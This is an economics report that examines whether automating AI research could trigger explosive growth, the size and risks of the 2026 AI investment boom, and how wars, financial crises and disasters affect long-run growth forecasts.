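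In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their model.

Past growth rates cannot determine the timing of the acceleration, even if they give the right return. The return is how strongly progress responds to extra research divided by how quickly research gets harder. If both numbers are half as large as expected, the return is unchanged but the acceleration takes twice as long.

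A company can start using better software almost immediately, but a better chip may have to wait years for a factory. Automating slightly more than 20 percent of chip research would therefore satisfy the condition, but the acceleration could still be slow. The simulation's six years begin only after AI has taken over software research, so they do not imply an explosion by 2032.

### What happens when tasks are weak links

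The condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At that value, if AI does 5 percent of production and the AI workforce becomes ten times as large, output eventually rises by about 12 percent. A workforce a hundred times as large raises output by about 26 percent, and further increases in the workforce can raise output without limit. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti used, the same 5 percent of tasks could never raise output by more than about 2 percent. Software could then improve explosively with little effect on GDP, unless AI kept taking over more tasks.

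Davidson and colleagues' result therefore depends on fast automation. Chan and colleagues caution that there is no good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow progress.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's tests, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the mix of short and long tasks in the tests, each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the research work that people still do.

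That would quickly raise the maximum possible amount of research. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, halving the remaining human work makes this maximum about six times as large. Growth explodes only if the returns for both the maximum and AI efficiency are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the maximum and 1.07 for efficiency. Even if tasks could not replace one another at all, the return for the maximum would still be about 1.35, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint.

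Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from across the published evidence, and software progress exploded in 49 percent of them. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about how fast AI is becoming more efficient accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

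Anthropic's research suggests slower automation than the METR tests do. The company estimates that the share of this research that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At that pace, AI would take over about half of the remaining work each year, compared with 92 percent on Tadepalli's trend. Using Anthropic's pace instead lowers the return of 3.45 to about 1, which would make hard-to-automate tasks as tight a constraint as efficiency. Five months of data from one company is little evidence, especially so early in automation, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on whether METR's tests resemble real research.

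### Too many researchers at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models overlook how hard it is to divide research among a rapidly growing workforce. In these models, technology can advance at any speed if there are enough researchers. But a team that repeats another team's discovery adds nothing, and some steps must wait for others. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement.

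Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better simulators, faster chips and tools for coordinating AI agents raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automated research may increase the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

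AI systems that do research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers because they can share code, results and everything they know without years of training. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. The objection mainly weakens the evidence from past growth. A return below 1 would still rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but a return above 1 would no longer guarantee one. Researchers could test the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and measuring how much more progress the larger groups make.

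### Scarce computing power and physical limits

AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Computing power was the most common concern in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It came up in eleven of the sixteen interviews that discussed possible constraints, and data came up in five.

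The formula gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If computing power for experiments provides half of the input to software research and AI researchers provide the other half, better software directly increases only half of the input. In the scenario with 5 percent automation elsewhere, the sum then falls from 1.32 to slightly below 1, even counting the extra chips from the other loops.

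According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest AI models. Researchers can sometimes use tests on much smaller models to predict how a method will work in a large one, and automated research might improve these predictions. Studies have not settled how well these predictions work or how easily AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

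Computing power is also growing quickly. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip progress at its usual pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power, which includes gains from both hardware and software, grows about tenfold a year. After little more than a year at that rate, companies could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost. However, part of the current growth comes from extra spending on hardware, which companies may not be able to keep increasing as quickly.

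Physical limits would eventually end any explosion. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can gain at most a factor of two by using the rest. Forethought describes accelerating growth as the first part of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off. The height of that curve matters more to an economic forecast than the date on which an equation reaches infinity, but Davidson and colleagues' condition does not give that height.

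### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI companies reported large increases in their use of AI for research in 2026. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures how much faster research became, because writing code is only part of the work.

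AI has also become better at choosing what to do next in research. In an April 2026 comparison by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues try to use such evidence to test the feedback loop. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Assuming a return to software research of 1, they calculate that each extra point must make AI research about 15 percent more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power.

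They put the actual gain at about 9 percent per point on the index. In a survey published in April 2026, engineers at Anthropic said AI made them about four times as productive. There was no clear evidence of any gain before AI coding agents appeared in early 2025. The index rose by 16 points from roughly then until the survey, and growth of 9 percent per point compounds to a factor of four.

The engineers probably overestimated the benefit. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest effect.

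The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. If the return to software research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the four-fold gain would be enough to pass it. The evidence therefore does not yet show whether AI research is above or below the threshold. Better estimates would require AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

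Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve rapidly at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising software or proving theorems, while improving slowly at messier work. Performance on AI research benchmarks would then explode, with much less effect on GDP.

### Automating production instead of research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating the production of goods and services is a surer route to faster growth than automating research. In the simplest case, machines can do any productive work a person can:

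$$Y = AK + BL$$

Output $Y$ comes from $K$ machines and $L$ workers, and $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each is. As in Korinek and Suh's scenario, reinvestment alone then makes the economy grow quickly, unless machines reproduce themselves slowly or people invest very little. If the machines also improve, growth accelerates.

In Davidson and colleagues' condition, fully automating production makes $f_Y$ equal to 1. The sum then reaches 1 without any automated research, and even a little automated research raises it above 1.

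Automating general research alone has a much smaller lasting effect if the return is one third, as Bloom and colleagues estimated. With population growth of 1 percent a year, the long-run growth rate of technology rises from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent.

The temporary effect could still be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of people doing research worldwide. A burst of research on this scale might produce the robots needed to automate production, and faster growth could then continue.

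Natural resources might prevent growth from accelerating forever, but growth could still be very fast. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which fixed resources such as land earn 5 percent of income and machines do all the work. If TFP rises by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent before automation. They doubt that resources will impose a strict limit soon, since sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth as people use.

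This route depends on robots that can do physical work and build more robots. The 2026 evidence on AI research provides little information about when such robots will exist. The route also depends on investors being willing to pay for the machines before they have produced anything.

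## Confidence and investment in the AI boom

The five largest US technology companies spent $381 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, two and a half times as much as in 2023, although AI had not yet clearly raised national productivity. Investors' confidence therefore affects growth directly, because it leads them to fund construction now and determines how much computing power will exist later. In a model by the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero, investors who overestimate AI's returns can make the economy permanently larger, provided they take long enough to discover their mistake.

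### The size of the boom

Wachter and Wachter compiled the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Percent of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

These totals include spending abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. None of the companies had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's total from contracts and stated plans. The boom is also very large by a narrower measure. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, puts US investment in data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

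Companies plan to build much more AI infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the US buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. The estimate assumes that companies complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt.

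The five companies increasingly rely on loans, leases and joint ventures to pay for what their own earnings no longer cover. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. Confidence therefore matters more, because a company that borrows may have to stop building when lenders become doubtful, while one that builds from its own profits can ignore a fall in its share price.

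So far, investors are paying mostly for future benefits. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on US productivity still appears small. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

### What the building has added to output

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened if data-centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual investment exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but GDP was only about 0.3 percent higher as a result. Imports account for almost all of the difference, because about 1 percent of GDP was spent on foreign equipment, which adds to other countries' output.

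Rising share prices added about as much to GDP as construction did, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies involved in the building boom account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Without construction and higher share prices, GDP would be about 0.6 percent smaller and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points higher.

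These estimates cover only demand, not any productivity gains from AI. For construction to keep adding to growth, investment has to keep rising. If investment stays at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend, the level Furman expects by the end of 2026, construction's contribution levels off, with GDP about 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028. If investment rises by another 0.5 percent of GDP each year, the gain is about 0.7 percent.

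The boom also draws resources away from other uses. The US economy was already close to full employment, so in the model the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which discourages investment in areas such as housing. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent, although interest rates are probably not the only reason.

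### How the boom could enlarge the economy for good

Furman's calculation treats the boom as a source of demand that can disappear again. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, considers whether the new capital could change the economy enough to make itself worth keeping. The July 2026 version of his paper describes a loop with four steps:

1. High share prices encourage building. When the market values a data centre at more than it costs to build, companies build more of them.
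2. AI does work that people used to do, so a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital.
3. Owners save a larger share of their income as they become richer, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate in the long run.
4. At a lower interest rate, owners accept a lower return on each machine, so the economy can support more machines.

The third step relies on research showing that richer households save more of any extra income. Caballero represents it with a simple equation:

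$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

Here $R$ is the long-run interest rate, $W$ is the owners' wealth, $\rho$ measures their impatience, and $\theta$ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. $R$ falls as $W$ rises.

An economy settles at the point where capital earns just enough for owners to keep replacing it. There is normally only one such point, because each extra machine earns less than the one before. While AI spreads, the return on capital stops falling, because AI systems supply labour that gives ordinary machines more to do. Meanwhile, owners get richer and the return they require keeps falling. Eventually AI runs short of power, data or work that firms can give it, and diminishing returns resume.

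In Caballero's worked example, $100 of capital earns a constant $8.90 a year while AI spreads. At the start, owners need $9.04 to cover wear and their required return, so they let the capital stock shrink. By the end they need only $8.68, so they add to it. The economy can therefore settle at a low level of capital, before AI has spread, or at a high level afterwards. Economists call this multiple equilibria. The table shows what his equations imply at each of these levels and at the threshold between them.

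| | Low-capital outcome | Threshold | High-capital outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 111 | 133 |
| Output (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage (low outcome = 100) | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 66.7 percent | 65.0 percent | 62.3 percent |
| Long-run interest rate | 3.0 percent | 2.9 percent | 2.6 percent |

Caballero chose the numbers to illustrate his argument rather than fitting them to a real economy. In his example, output ends up 11 percent higher and then stops growing, so the boom raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Workers receive a smaller share of income, but their wages are higher because the high-capital economy also has more of the ordinary equipment they use.

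### When only one outcome exists

If owners do not save a larger share as they become richer ($\theta = 0$), the return they require never falls, and the economy almost always has a single outcome. The high-capital outcome also disappears if AI can take over too little work before power or data run short. In the example, AI's capacity must be more than about 36 percent of what Caballero assumes. The high-capital outcome also cannot last if the wages that AI saves do not cover the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

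AI can also be so profitable that only one outcome is possible. If it earns, from the start, the return that owners require, they will keep investing until they reach the high level, even without overvaluation.

The example is extremely sensitive to how quickly capital wears out. Caballero assumes 5 percent a year, and with his other numbers unchanged, both outcomes exist only if the rate is between about 4.9 and 5.2 percent. Below that range only the high outcome exists, and above it only the low one. Even unlimited AI capacity would raise the upper limit only to about 7.4 percent.

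Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment wears out at 25 percent a year. This rate is not directly comparable with Caballero's, which covers all capital, including buildings. His theory could still be right, because a different set of numbers could produce two outcomes even if capital wears out faster. But nobody can say whether the real economy has one possible outcome or two until someone measures AI's returns, its capacity and how its owners save.

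### Why the overvaluation has to last

Suppose the economy starts at the low level and investors judge AI's returns correctly. A large AI sector would pay for itself once it existed, but while it was being built, capital would earn less than its owners require. The economy therefore never reaches the high level if share prices are correct.

Some older theories of economic development also have two outcomes, but in them expectations of a boom can prove correct because they lead everyone to invest. In Caballero's model, investors have to overestimate what AI capital earns for the boom to start. Their mistake raises share prices, which leads companies to build. Once the capital stock passes the threshold, the economy continues to the high level even as investors correct their mistake. Share prices fall but remain high enough to support the larger capital stock.

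Investors learn from disappointing returns, so the economy has only a limited time to reach the threshold. In the example, investors start by overestimating returns by 5 percentage points a year, far more than the 0.3 points needed to make the high outcome possible. The economy passes the threshold if this error takes 20 years to halve, but falls short if it halves in one year, because a small remaining error raises share prices only slightly and companies build too slowly.

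When confidence fades too early, share prices drop suddenly to a level that suits an economy with little AI. Companies no longer replace all the equipment that wears out, and the capital stock shrinks back to where it started. The loop then runs in reverse, as owners become poorer and require higher returns. In the model, owners bear all the losses, and wages never fall below their starting level. A real crash would probably hurt workers more, because the model has no unemployment and no lenders that can fail.

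The current boom also differs from Caballero's model, in which owners finance construction by consuming less. In the United States, rising share prices have led people to consume more. *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that higher share prices accounted for about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Imports and weaker investment elsewhere, rather than lower consumption, seem to have provided the resources for the data centres.

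Caballero expects interest rates to rise during the AI boom and end up lower than before it. He points to a study by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fall around the release of major AI models. This is weak support, since yields can also fall for other reasons, such as lower expectations of growth. Wachter and Wachter's model implies that interest rates will end up as much as half a percentage point higher than before, because people who expect to be richer save less today. Higher rates during the boom would fit both models, so interest rates could distinguish between them only after AI has spread widely.

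### A model in which investors foresee the returns

In Epoch AI's GATE model, too, higher output pays for more computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks and raises output again. But the model's investors foresee the returns correctly, so they spend heavily before the gains arrive.

If a user lowers AI's productivity in GATE's settings, the simulated investors know this in advance and build less. The model therefore cannot produce a stock of unwanted data centres or a sudden loss of confidence. It is useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions about AI were true, but it cannot simulate what happens when investors act on false assumptions.

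In GATE, very high investment is a sign that AI will be very productive, whereas in Caballero's model the same spending may show only that investors believe it will be.

### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to work out what managers must expect. They start from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022. If AI equipment wears out at 25 percent a year, this was enough to maintain capital worth $620 billion. Maintaining that capital for four years would also have cost $620 billion, but the companies are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

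The next step assumes that a company wants $m$ times as much capital when its productivity is $m$ times as high. The companies replace the first year's wear, expand their capital to the new level, and maintain it for three more years. In billions of dollars:

$$155 + 620(m-1) + 3 \times 0.25 \times 620m = 2{,}452$$

The solution is about 2.7, so to expect the investment not to lose money, managers must expect productivity in the AI sector to be about that many times as high as before the boom. The spending figure for 2027 is uncertain, but it makes only a modest difference. If spending that year only matches the forecast for 2026, the solution is 2.4.

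A jump of this size adds only about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, because the AI sector made up 3 percent of the economy before the boom. The higher figures in Wachter and Wachter's range of 5 to 58 percent come from assuming further jumps of the same size.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed probability | AI sector's share of output | Cumulative gain in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 8 percent | 5 percent |
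| One | 50 percent | 19 percent | 20 percent |
| Two | 25 percent | 39 percent | 58 percent |

Wachter and Wachter calculate the probabilities by assuming a 50 percent chance of another jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose that figure to represent maximum uncertainty, so only the first row follows from the spending. For later years they infer a 4 percent annual chance of a jump from the level of US share prices. If shares are overvalued, that 4 percent is too high.

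Managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention collective optimism, as in the 1990s, and rivalry, which can lead each company to build for customers that its competitors also expect to win. In slides from May 2026, they also said that the technology might develop differently, for example if larger models stop bringing the expected improvements, and they called the implied productivity gain an upper bound. In their June paper, they allow for errors in both directions, because cautious managers may invest too little and companies with market power may hold back to keep prices high.

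Spending alone does not show whether managers are right, because those who overestimate returns build as eagerly as those who judge them correctly. AI companies' earnings would be better evidence. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 percent return, on top of the 25 percent needed to replace worn-out equipment. With 2.7 times the original capital, or about $1.7 trillion, the companies would have to earn roughly $670 billion a year after paying running costs such as staff and electricity. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if AI does not become productive enough to support such earnings.

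### What a loss of confidence would cost

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published in January, considers both the possibility that AI succeeds and the possibility that it disappoints. If companies adopt AI quickly, world growth in 2026 could be as much as 0.3 percentage points above the IMF's forecast of 3.3 percent. In the medium term, AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, depending on how fast it spreads and how well countries have prepared for it.

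The IMF refers to an October 2025 scenario for what would happen if AI disappoints, in which world growth in 2026 is about 0.4 percentage points lower. The scenario combines a moderate fall in AI share prices with generally tighter financial conditions, so the fall in share prices would account for only part of the lower growth.

AI's medium-term gains could make up for a one-year loss of that size in half a year if they added 0.8 points a year, or in four years if they added 0.1 points. But the loss would occur in a scenario where AI disappoints, and in that scenario the gains might never come.

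Furman's estimate for the United States, which uses the Federal Reserve's model, is also fairly mild. If the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which would not be a recession. However, the model may understate the damage. Furman warns in *What If?* that it tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods, and that it represents the financial system poorly.

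The cost depends heavily on how far share prices fall. Econbrowser uses an estimate that people spend 2.7 cents less a year for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion fall in the stock market would then reduce consumption by about $81 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Econbrowser concludes that the effect on consumption would not by itself shrink the economy, though a disorderly fall could create enough uncertainty to reduce other spending too.

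A larger fall in share prices would be much more serious. In *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*, Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) report that US shares were worth 226 percent of annual output in early 2026, compared with 132 percent in 2001. They estimate that shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, because company earnings were stronger. But the same percentage fall would now destroy far more wealth relative to the economy.

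If spending falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of stock wealth lost, a 25 percent fall in the whole US market would reduce spending by about 1.5 percent of GDP. The direct effect on US consumption would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) also projects substantial declines in US consumption if the market falls by 25, 35 or 50 percent.

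### What the telecom boom left behind

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s shows that a financial failure can leave useful capital behind. Telecom investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP, well below the 2.4 percent that the five technology companies expect to spend in 2026. Network companies laid fibre-optic cable, but internet traffic did not grow quickly enough for them to pay their debts. The Nasdaq share index, which included many internet and telecom companies, fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002.

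Shareholders and lenders lost their money, but the cables stayed in the ground. New owners bought networks cheaply and used them to carry growing internet traffic, including streaming video. The investment was therefore less wasteful for the economy than for the people who paid for it.

AI data centres would probably leave less behind than fibre-optic cable, which lasts for decades and could still be used once demand caught up. At Wachter and Wachter's rate of wear, today's AI equipment will retain less than a third of its value after four years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. The rest goes to buildings and power supply, which would remain useful for much longer.

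Wachter and Wachter consider the American railways the closest historical comparison. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and its owners eventually abandoned about 63 percent of it. But most of the abandonment came decades later, after cars and highways had replaced many trains. Output per person nearly tripled during the railway era, so overbuilding can accompany a large and lasting gain. The comparison is less reassuring if demand for AI arrives late, because companies would have to replace most of their chips.

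The wider economy recovered fairly quickly from the telecom crash, and the US recession of 2001 lasted only eight months. Shareholders and bondholders bore much of the loss, and the banking system survived. If AI companies keep borrowing more, a similar fall in confidence could cause greater losses for banks and other lenders, and economies often take many years to recover from financial crises.

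## War, financial crisis and disaster in growth forecasts

In January 2026 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent that year. At the end of February war broke out in the Middle East and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. By October oil cost more than $100 a barrel, yet the IMF had lowered its growth forecast by only 0.2 percentage points, partly because companies were spending so much on AI equipment. A shock that barely changes one year's growth can still leave an economy smaller for decades, and many forecasts of AI's effect on growth omit such shocks.

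### The IMF's forecasts during 2026

The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), a chapter of its April outlook, gives a main forecast and two worse scenarios. The main forecast assumes that the war will last a few more weeks and that oil exports will return to normal by the middle of the year. In July the IMF moved the expected return to normal to March 2027, and in October it moved it again, to October 2027.

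| Forecast | Oil price in 2026, per barrel | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Output in 2027 compared with the pre-war forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | $62 | 3.4 percent | 3.2 percent | 0 |
| April, main forecast | $82 | 3.1 percent | 3.2 percent | −0.3 percent |
| April, adverse scenario | $100 | 2.5 percent | 3.0 percent | −1.1 percent |
| April, severe scenario | $110 | About 2 percent | 2.2 percent | −2.3 percent |
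| July | $89 | 3.0 percent | 3.4 percent | −0.2 percent |
| October | $96 | 3.1 percent | 3.4 percent | −0.1 percent |

The pre-war growth rates are what the IMF would have published in April if there had been no war, and the pre-war oil price comes from its January forecast. The last column compounds the two years of growth.

The October oil price is close to the one in April's adverse scenario, but expected growth is 0.6 points higher. Part of the reason is that the scenario also assumed that people would expect higher inflation and that lenders would charge companies more. These two assumptions accounted for nearly half of the scenario's lost growth in 2026. In reality, financial conditions tightened sharply in April and then eased, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) from July.

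Oil producers and consumers also adapted. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had responded. Gulf exporters rerouted some of their oil, other countries produced more, and buyers used up stocks. The world economy also needs less oil per unit of output than it once did. Together, these changes reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

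*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF attributes most of the small improvement in its October forecast to AI investment. It is hard to say how much of the war's damage this investment offset. The October forecast for 2026 is 0.3 points below the pre-war one, equal to the estimated loss from the energy shock. The pre-war forecast already allowed for strong technology spending, so any further boost from AI since then was either small or cancelled out by something else. By these figures, the oil market's adjustments did more than AI investment to protect world growth, and some of them cannot continue for long. The IMF warned in October that oil stocks were falling towards levels at which prices could jump.

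Growth differed widely between countries, which the world average does not show. AI spending helped a few countries greatly. In the first quarter of 2026, growth in the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) exceeded the IMF's April forecast by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea's economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5 percent, compared with the IMF's forecast of 1.8 percent, even though the country imports much of its energy from the Middle East. The 2026 forecast for Saudi Arabia went from 3.1 percent growth in April to a 3.3 percent contraction in October.

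These forecasts treat AI mainly as a source of spending. In July the IMF assumed that the AI boom would slow and did not add a separate boost to productivity. So although AI spending offset an oil shock, that is not evidence that AI will raise growth in the 2030s.

### When growth recovers but output does not

The IMF called its July forecast a "V-shaped recovery" because growth dips in 2026 and rebounds in 2027. A rebound in the growth rate does not necessarily return output to its old path. If an economy that had been growing by 2 percent a year shrinks by 8 percent in one year and then resumes its 2 percent growth, its output remains about 10 percent below where it would have been.

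The table compares three possible results of a shock to an economy that produces 100 units and would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

| Years after the shock | Full recovery | Permanent 10 percent loss | Growth lower by 0.5 points forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 110 | 116 |
| 25 | 164 | 148 | 145 |
| 50 | 269 | 242 | 211 |

A lasting slowdown in growth looks milder than a permanent loss of output followed by growth at the old rate for about two decades, and then becomes worse. Countries have followed different paths after banking crises. Turkey eventually returned to its earlier trend after its 2000 crisis. Sweden returned to its old growth rate after 1991 but did not make up the lost output, while Japan kept falling further behind its old trend. Mexico overtook its previous trend after 1994.

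### How much output crises have cost

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, tested the traditional view of business cycles, in which an economy catches up after a recession. Using data from rich, middle-income and poor countries, they found that large output losses from financial crises, and from some kinds of political crisis, were very persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but they found no significant rebound after financial crises.

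In their sample of 190 countries, the lasting loss was about 10 percent of output after a banking crisis and about 5 percent after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, an update with data for 1974 to 2012, Cerra and Saxena (2018) concluded that all types of recession cause permanent losses.

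A permanent 10 percent loss of output would cancel much of the gain many forecasters expect from AI. If AI raised annual growth from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, output after 20 years would be 10.3 percent higher than without AI. A single banking crisis of average size would then reduce output to slightly below the path without AI. Making up such a loss would take more than a century if AI added 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, as in the CBO's projection, and about seven years if it added Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points.

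One objection to the 10 percent figure is possible selection bias, which a reader raised on the political economist Chris Blattman's blog. Crises do not strike countries at random. A country that has a banking crisis may already have been heading for slower growth because of weak institutions or bad policy, in which case the figure includes losses that the crisis did not cause. Cerra and Saxena report that their results for financial crises hold under different assumptions about whether crises have independent causes, which answers part of this objection.

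Choosing the trend is a harder problem. Cerra and Saxena also found that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises. If a lending boom had pushed output above a sustainable level, some of the measured loss is output that would not have lasted anyway. After an AI crash, anyone measuring the damage would likewise have to decide whether growth in 2026 was normal. Blattman adds that the 2008 paper lacks a chart of growth rates after a crisis, which would help show whether the damage is a single drop or a lasting slowdown.

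Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on Cerra and Saxena's update, describes the long-run harm to the US economy from the crisis of 2007 to 2009 as far from zero, but much smaller than its author had expected six years earlier. Cerra and Saxena point out that the path of US output after the crisis resembled that of other countries after theirs, so causes peculiar to the United States, such as its ageing population, cannot fully explain it.

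Lower investment by firms during a crisis is one likely cause of lasting damage. New equipment often contains new technology, so firms that postpone buying it also adopt the technology later, and their productivity is lower for years. This risk is especially large for AI forecasts, because the expected gains depend on companies continuing to buy chips that wear out quickly.

The pandemic recession of 2020 fits the pessimistic view less well. By early 2024 US output had passed its pre-pandemic trend, although many low-income countries were still well below theirs. The US government had supported household incomes on a huge scale, and the banking system stayed sound. A forecaster who applied the 10 percent loss to every deep recession would have greatly underestimated US output.

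### Wars and natural disasters

Balima, Ladreit and colleagues at the IMF (2026) studied wars fought between 1946 and 2024, excluding skirmishes and isolated attacks too small to affect a whole economy. In countries where fighting took place, output fell by an average of about 7 percent over five years, and the loss lasted more than a decade. When peace held, output recovered somewhat, mainly because people returned to work, but investment and productivity stayed weak. Neighbours and trading partners lost much less, and their losses gradually faded.

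The same team concludes that wars usually cost more than financial crises. That is hard to reconcile with a 10 percent loss from banking crises, unless the wider category of financial crises includes many milder ones. The two studies also cover different years and use different methods. A reasonable estimate of the lasting cost of a major crisis is between a few percent and 10 percent, though it probably varies widely between countries.

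This evidence suggests that the war of 2026 will cause permanent losses in the countries where the fighting is and temporary losses elsewhere. The IMF's October forecasts show a similar pattern, with world output in 2027 only about 0.1 percent below its pre-war path. But the war has already lasted much longer than the IMF assumed in April.

Economists disagree more sharply about natural disasters. Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina studied tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and found that a cyclone in the strongest tenth left national income per person about 7 percent lower 20 years later, with no recovery during that time. Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues compared countries hit by disasters with combinations of similar countries that escaped them. They found lasting damage only after extremely large disasters, and that result came from two cases in which a political revolution followed. The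 effect disappeared once they controlled for the revolutions.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose their disasters. Cavallo and colleagues ranked disasters by the share of the population killed, which depends on how rich and well governed a country is, and they had very few extreme cases to work with. Hsiang and Jina avoided this dependence by measuring wind speeds. Their cyclone study has the better measure of the shock itself, but it is less informative about earthquakes, floods or droughts.

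### Why a central forecast is too high on average

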